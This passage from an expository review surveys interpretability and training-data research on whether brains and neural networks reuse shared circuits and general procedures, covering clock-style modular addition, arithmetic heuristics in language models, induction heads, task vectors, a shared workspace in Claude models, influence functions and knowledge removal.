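The shared parts in this study were recognising a colour and moving the eyes. Both views of general intelligence predict this kind of sharing, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A more relevant finding is that the monkeys' brains could connect the same colour pattern to different movements, depending on the task. But the monkeys had already trained on all three tasks for months, and Tafazoli and colleagues didn't test whether the shared parts helped them learn a new one.

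Experiments with people partly fill this gap. The review *Cognitive Control* describes studies in which people were told to combine familiar rules in new ways and often responded correctly on the first attempt. Classifiers trained to identify the rules from fMRI scans during familiar tasks also identified them in the new combinations. But the experimenters had built all these tasks from a common set of rules, so they knew which parts to look for. No such list exists for chess and cooking, so a researcher would have to guess what they share before training a classifier to find it.

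## The circuits and training data of neural networks

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial neural network and change any internal value during a calculation, whereas neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of a brain's cells at once. Researchers use this access to networks to look for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out a task. Much of this work has been on addition.

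### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, and in the same way 60 + 80 gives 27, which is 140 minus 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

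At first it only memorised. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. By then it had learned to add by turning numbers into angles:

1. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle. At one of the frequencies it uses, each step of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. Leaving out whole turns, 60 becomes 156.1° and 80 becomes 328.1°.
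2. It combines the two using the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$ and the matching one for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of 156.1° + 328.1°, which is 124.2° after removing a full turn.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 124.2°. The angle for 27 is also 124.2°, so 27 scores 1, the maximum.
4. It repeats this at four other frequencies and adds up the scores.

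One frequency isn't enough, because wrong answers can land at almost the same angle as the right one. The table shows the scores of three possible answers, assuming all five frequencies count equally.

| Answer | 14/113 | 35/113 | 41/113 | 42/113 | 52/113 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

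When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They also found that the method had been developing while the network still appeared to be only memorising. The sudden improvement came later, as the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For a time, therefore, the network contained both the memorised answers and the method, but its test scores did not show the method.

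The same method also works for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a small transformer turns multiplication on a circle into addition by using exponents. With seven numbers on the circle, for example, 6 is $3^3$ and 4 is $3^4$, so 6 × 4 is $3^7$, which comes to 3. Earlier researchers had concluded that multiplication needed a different, messier method because they had analysed the network with mathematics suited to addition. Two circuits can therefore look unrelated until someone finds the right description. But separate networks learned to add and to multiply, so the same method appeared twice without any network reusing another's parts.

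### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with many other skills. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with up to 70 billion weights and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". To find which parts of a model mattered, they gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one part's output with the output that part had produced for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the part as important if the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. In their main model, Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems.

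They then looked at single neurons in these parts and found that about 200 in each of the later layers were enough to do the arithmetic. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as both numbers being odd. No neuron responds to 158 alone, but their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by about 29 points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems.

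Even here, some neurons are reused. For each of the four operations, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation, and the rest were also important for at least one other. On problems the models got wrong, plenty of rules applied but gave the right answer too little support.

Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a whole number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single unit, so the models have no separate digits to carry between. They accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole method, including the rare cases. Transformers can therefore learn a complete procedure for addition, though a model that learns from ordinary text may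 not.

Larger models seem to mix the two approaches. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines positions on circles with a position along a line. They propose that the models add by rotation, much as Nanda's network does, and found that the helix also matters for subtraction, multiplication and division. This account is partly compatible with the bag of heuristics, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number follows a rule about last digits and also has a periodic response, with a period of ten.

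*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes other studies that found components for routing carries and separate groups of neurons for each digit's position. But according to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models that write an answer from left to right look only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the hundreds add up to 7 and the tens to 9, so a model that looks one column ahead will start its answer with a 7. The correct answer is 808, because the units add up to 18, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 8.

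This shortcut works much better for adding two numbers than for adding four. When there are two numbers, the next column leaves the carry uncertain only if its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens 10% of the time with random digits. When there are four, the carry from the column after that can be as high as 3, so any total ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the carry uncertain, which happens 30% of the time. A model using the shortcut can therefore add pairs of numbers well enough to seem to know the carrying procedure.

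### The same circuit in different subjects

A circuit for arithmetic is better evidence for the procedure view if it also works outside arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A review of the paper describes a pattern of activity that responds when one number ends in 6 and another ends in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. The pattern also appears when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet.

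A neural network can reuse a whole calculation for different tasks. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, examined how Llama 3.1 8B works out what month comes six months after August. They found that it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 into February, instead of counting through the months or going round a circle of twelve. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found one addition circuit that handles plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The paper also describes a circuit that tracks how much space is left before a text has to end. The same model uses this circuit to predict where a tweet quoted in a news article will stop and to line up tables made of typed characters.

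Some circuits work with any kind of text. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Zorbin Klate" appears in a text and "Zorbin" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Klate" next. One part of the network first labels each word with the word before it, so "Klate" carries the label "Zorbin". When "Zorbin" appears again, the induction head finds the word with that label and copies it. This works equally well for names, computer code and random symbols. Removing induction heads from small models greatly weakened their ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

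A network can also represent a task separately from the words it is applied to. In 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson, and separately Eric Todd and colleagues, recorded a model's internal activity after it had read examples such as "hot, cold" and "big, small". They then inserted this activity, often called a task vector, into the model while it processed a new word with no examples. Given "light", the model then tends to answer "dark". The vector works in prompts it didn't come from, but it only specifies the task of giving an opposite, and the model still uses its weights to find one.

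Some of the parts that two circuits share only process the question, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) counts the shared parts and also tests whether the circuit for one task can perform the other. Changing the shared parts is another good test. In 2024, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. One task was to work out who received something in a sentence about two people, and the other was to name the colour of an object from a list. The circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads (parts that move information between words). Adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the other one raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

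These are real cases of reuse, but copying a word, adding six and counting down are much smaller steps than the procedure view's main candidates. A model might use all three to plan a dinner and still set subgoals in a way that works only for cooking.

### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Training a network on many tasks at once lets researchers study how it combines such parts. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so it can hold information over time. In one task it had to respond towards a signal, in another away from it, and in others it had to wait before responding.

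Groups of units in the network specialised in particular processes, and many of these groups served several tasks. The network could also follow combined instructions. When Yang and colleagues added the input for "respond away" to the one for "wait, then respond towards" and subtracted the one for "respond towards", the network waited and then responded away from the signal.

Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo (2024) studied how activity changes over time in networks trained on many tasks. Tasks that required remembering a direction all used the same ring of stable states, in which each point stood for one direction. Damaging a group of units impaired the tasks that needed that group's computation, but not others. A network that had already learned some tasks could also learn a new one quickly by rearranging these shared patterns of activity. The experiment on monkeys did not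 test this last point.

Both teams used networks that were tiny compared with language models, and tasks that people had designed from a few common elements, such as waiting and choosing a direction. It is unsurprising that a network would share parts between tasks that overlap this much.

### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that its Claude models have a common store of information that many circuits can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) matched each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary to the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later in the text. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

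Some of these patterns stand for ideas that the model uses without writing them down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 activates the pattern for "spider" and answers 8. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

If many circuits read the same pattern, replacing that pattern should change all their outputs. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" in separate questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. They tested sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the replacement's strength. Replacements worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because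 the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the method misses the model's patterns for them.

The model can do other tasks without this store. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, it answered Gabriel García Márquez, but replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the store changed its answer to Victor Hugo. After the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text, across many layers. This hardly affected the model's performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive, but the strongest version of the removal reduced its accuracy on two-step questions, like the one about the spider, to nearly zero.

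The paper compares these patterns to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes share information through a store of limited capacity. It takes no position on whether the models have experiences. Such a workspace would be equally useful to general procedures and to narrow skills that pass results to one another. Removing the patterns harmed performance in mathematics less when the model wrote out its steps, which suggests that the model mainly lost a place to store interim results.

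However, the patterns also show some of the order in which a model works. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent one after another. So a model may follow a general procedure even if it completes each step with rules of thumb, much as Levesque's pamphlet on addition begins with a small table.

Anthropic did these experiments on its own models, though other researchers can apply the method to models with public weights. The report also had some outside scrutiny before publication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that it changed partly in response to their questions.

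### Tracing answers to the training text

Another way to find out whether a model uses a procedure is to examine which training documents influenced its answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They sampled 5 million documents from the models' pretraining text and estimated how much each one affected the answers to 80 questions per model. Forty questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and forty needed simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line or solving an equation.

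Measuring a document's effect exactly requires training the model again without it, which would take far too much computation to do 5 million times. Ruis and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect using the model's existing weights. As a check, they repeated a smaller, later stage of training without the documents that had the highest estimates. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

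| | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mattered | Mostly different for each question | Often the same for questions of the same type |
| Effect of a single document | Usually larger | Usually smaller |
| Answer present in the 500 most influential documents | 55% of questions (smaller model), 30% (larger model) | Almost never |

Documents in the sample that contained the mathematical answer rarely had much influence, so the last row isn't due to the answers being missing. For slopes, the influential documents often explained how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code. This is what one would expect if the model had learned a method and applied it to new numbers.

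Ruis and colleagues note that they found this only within one type of problem. A document that helps with every slope problem is evidence of a procedure for finding slopes, like carrying in addition. Computer code may have a wider effect, since it was over-represented among the influential documents for all the mathematical tasks. But it was over-represented both among documents that made the models' answers more likely and among those that made them less likely, so its overall benefit is unclear.

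### Removing facts and keeping methods

If models store methods separately from facts, it might be possible to keep only the methods. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed this in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He wants researchers to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core, which "contains the algorithms" and strategies for solving problems (quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*). Such a model could be small and look up facts when it needed them. Karpathy also thinks stored knowledge may hold models back by encouraging them to rely on memory.

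An experiment published the same month comes close to testing this idea. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. They estimated how much nudging the weights in different directions would raise the model's average error over a large sample of text. Suppose one nudge adds 100 units of error to one text in a million and none to the rest, while another adds 0.01 units to every text. The first ruins a memorised passage but raises the average by only 0.0001, a hundredth as much as the second. The researchers removed the directions with the smallest average effect from three of the model's 32 layers.

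| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Reasoning and the use of supplied facts survived much better than recall, as Karpathy's idea would predict, but arithmetic did not. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote "20 + 80 + 160", but the original answered 260 and the edited model 220. The edited model had kept the method for solving the problem but could no longer do the final sum.

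This is what we would expect if models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, each useful for only a few sums. But Merullo and colleagues warn that the removed directions could also have held a precise method, such as rotation on a helix, that most text never uses. Their measure separates what a model uses for many texts from what it uses for few, and a procedure can belong to either group.

The same is true of facts. The edited model still did about as well on common ones, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%. It therefore retained a mixture of methods and widely used knowledge. It also kept at least 74% of its score on factual questions from memory, so it was far from being a core without facts. Its predictions of ordinary text became somewhat worse.

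The figures for logic may be slightly too high, because some of the tests have only two possible answers and guessing scores about 50%. A model that falls from 80% to 76% on such a test keeps 95% of its score but only 87% of its advantage over guessing. This effect is too small to explain the gap between logic and arithmetic.

A stricter test of the cognitive core would remove much more of a model's knowledge and then give it textbooks on the subjects it no longer knew. If it could learn to solve the textbook problems about as well as the original model, the removed facts would have been unnecessary for reasoning. If it couldn't, some of what looked like factual knowledge would have been part of how the model reasons.
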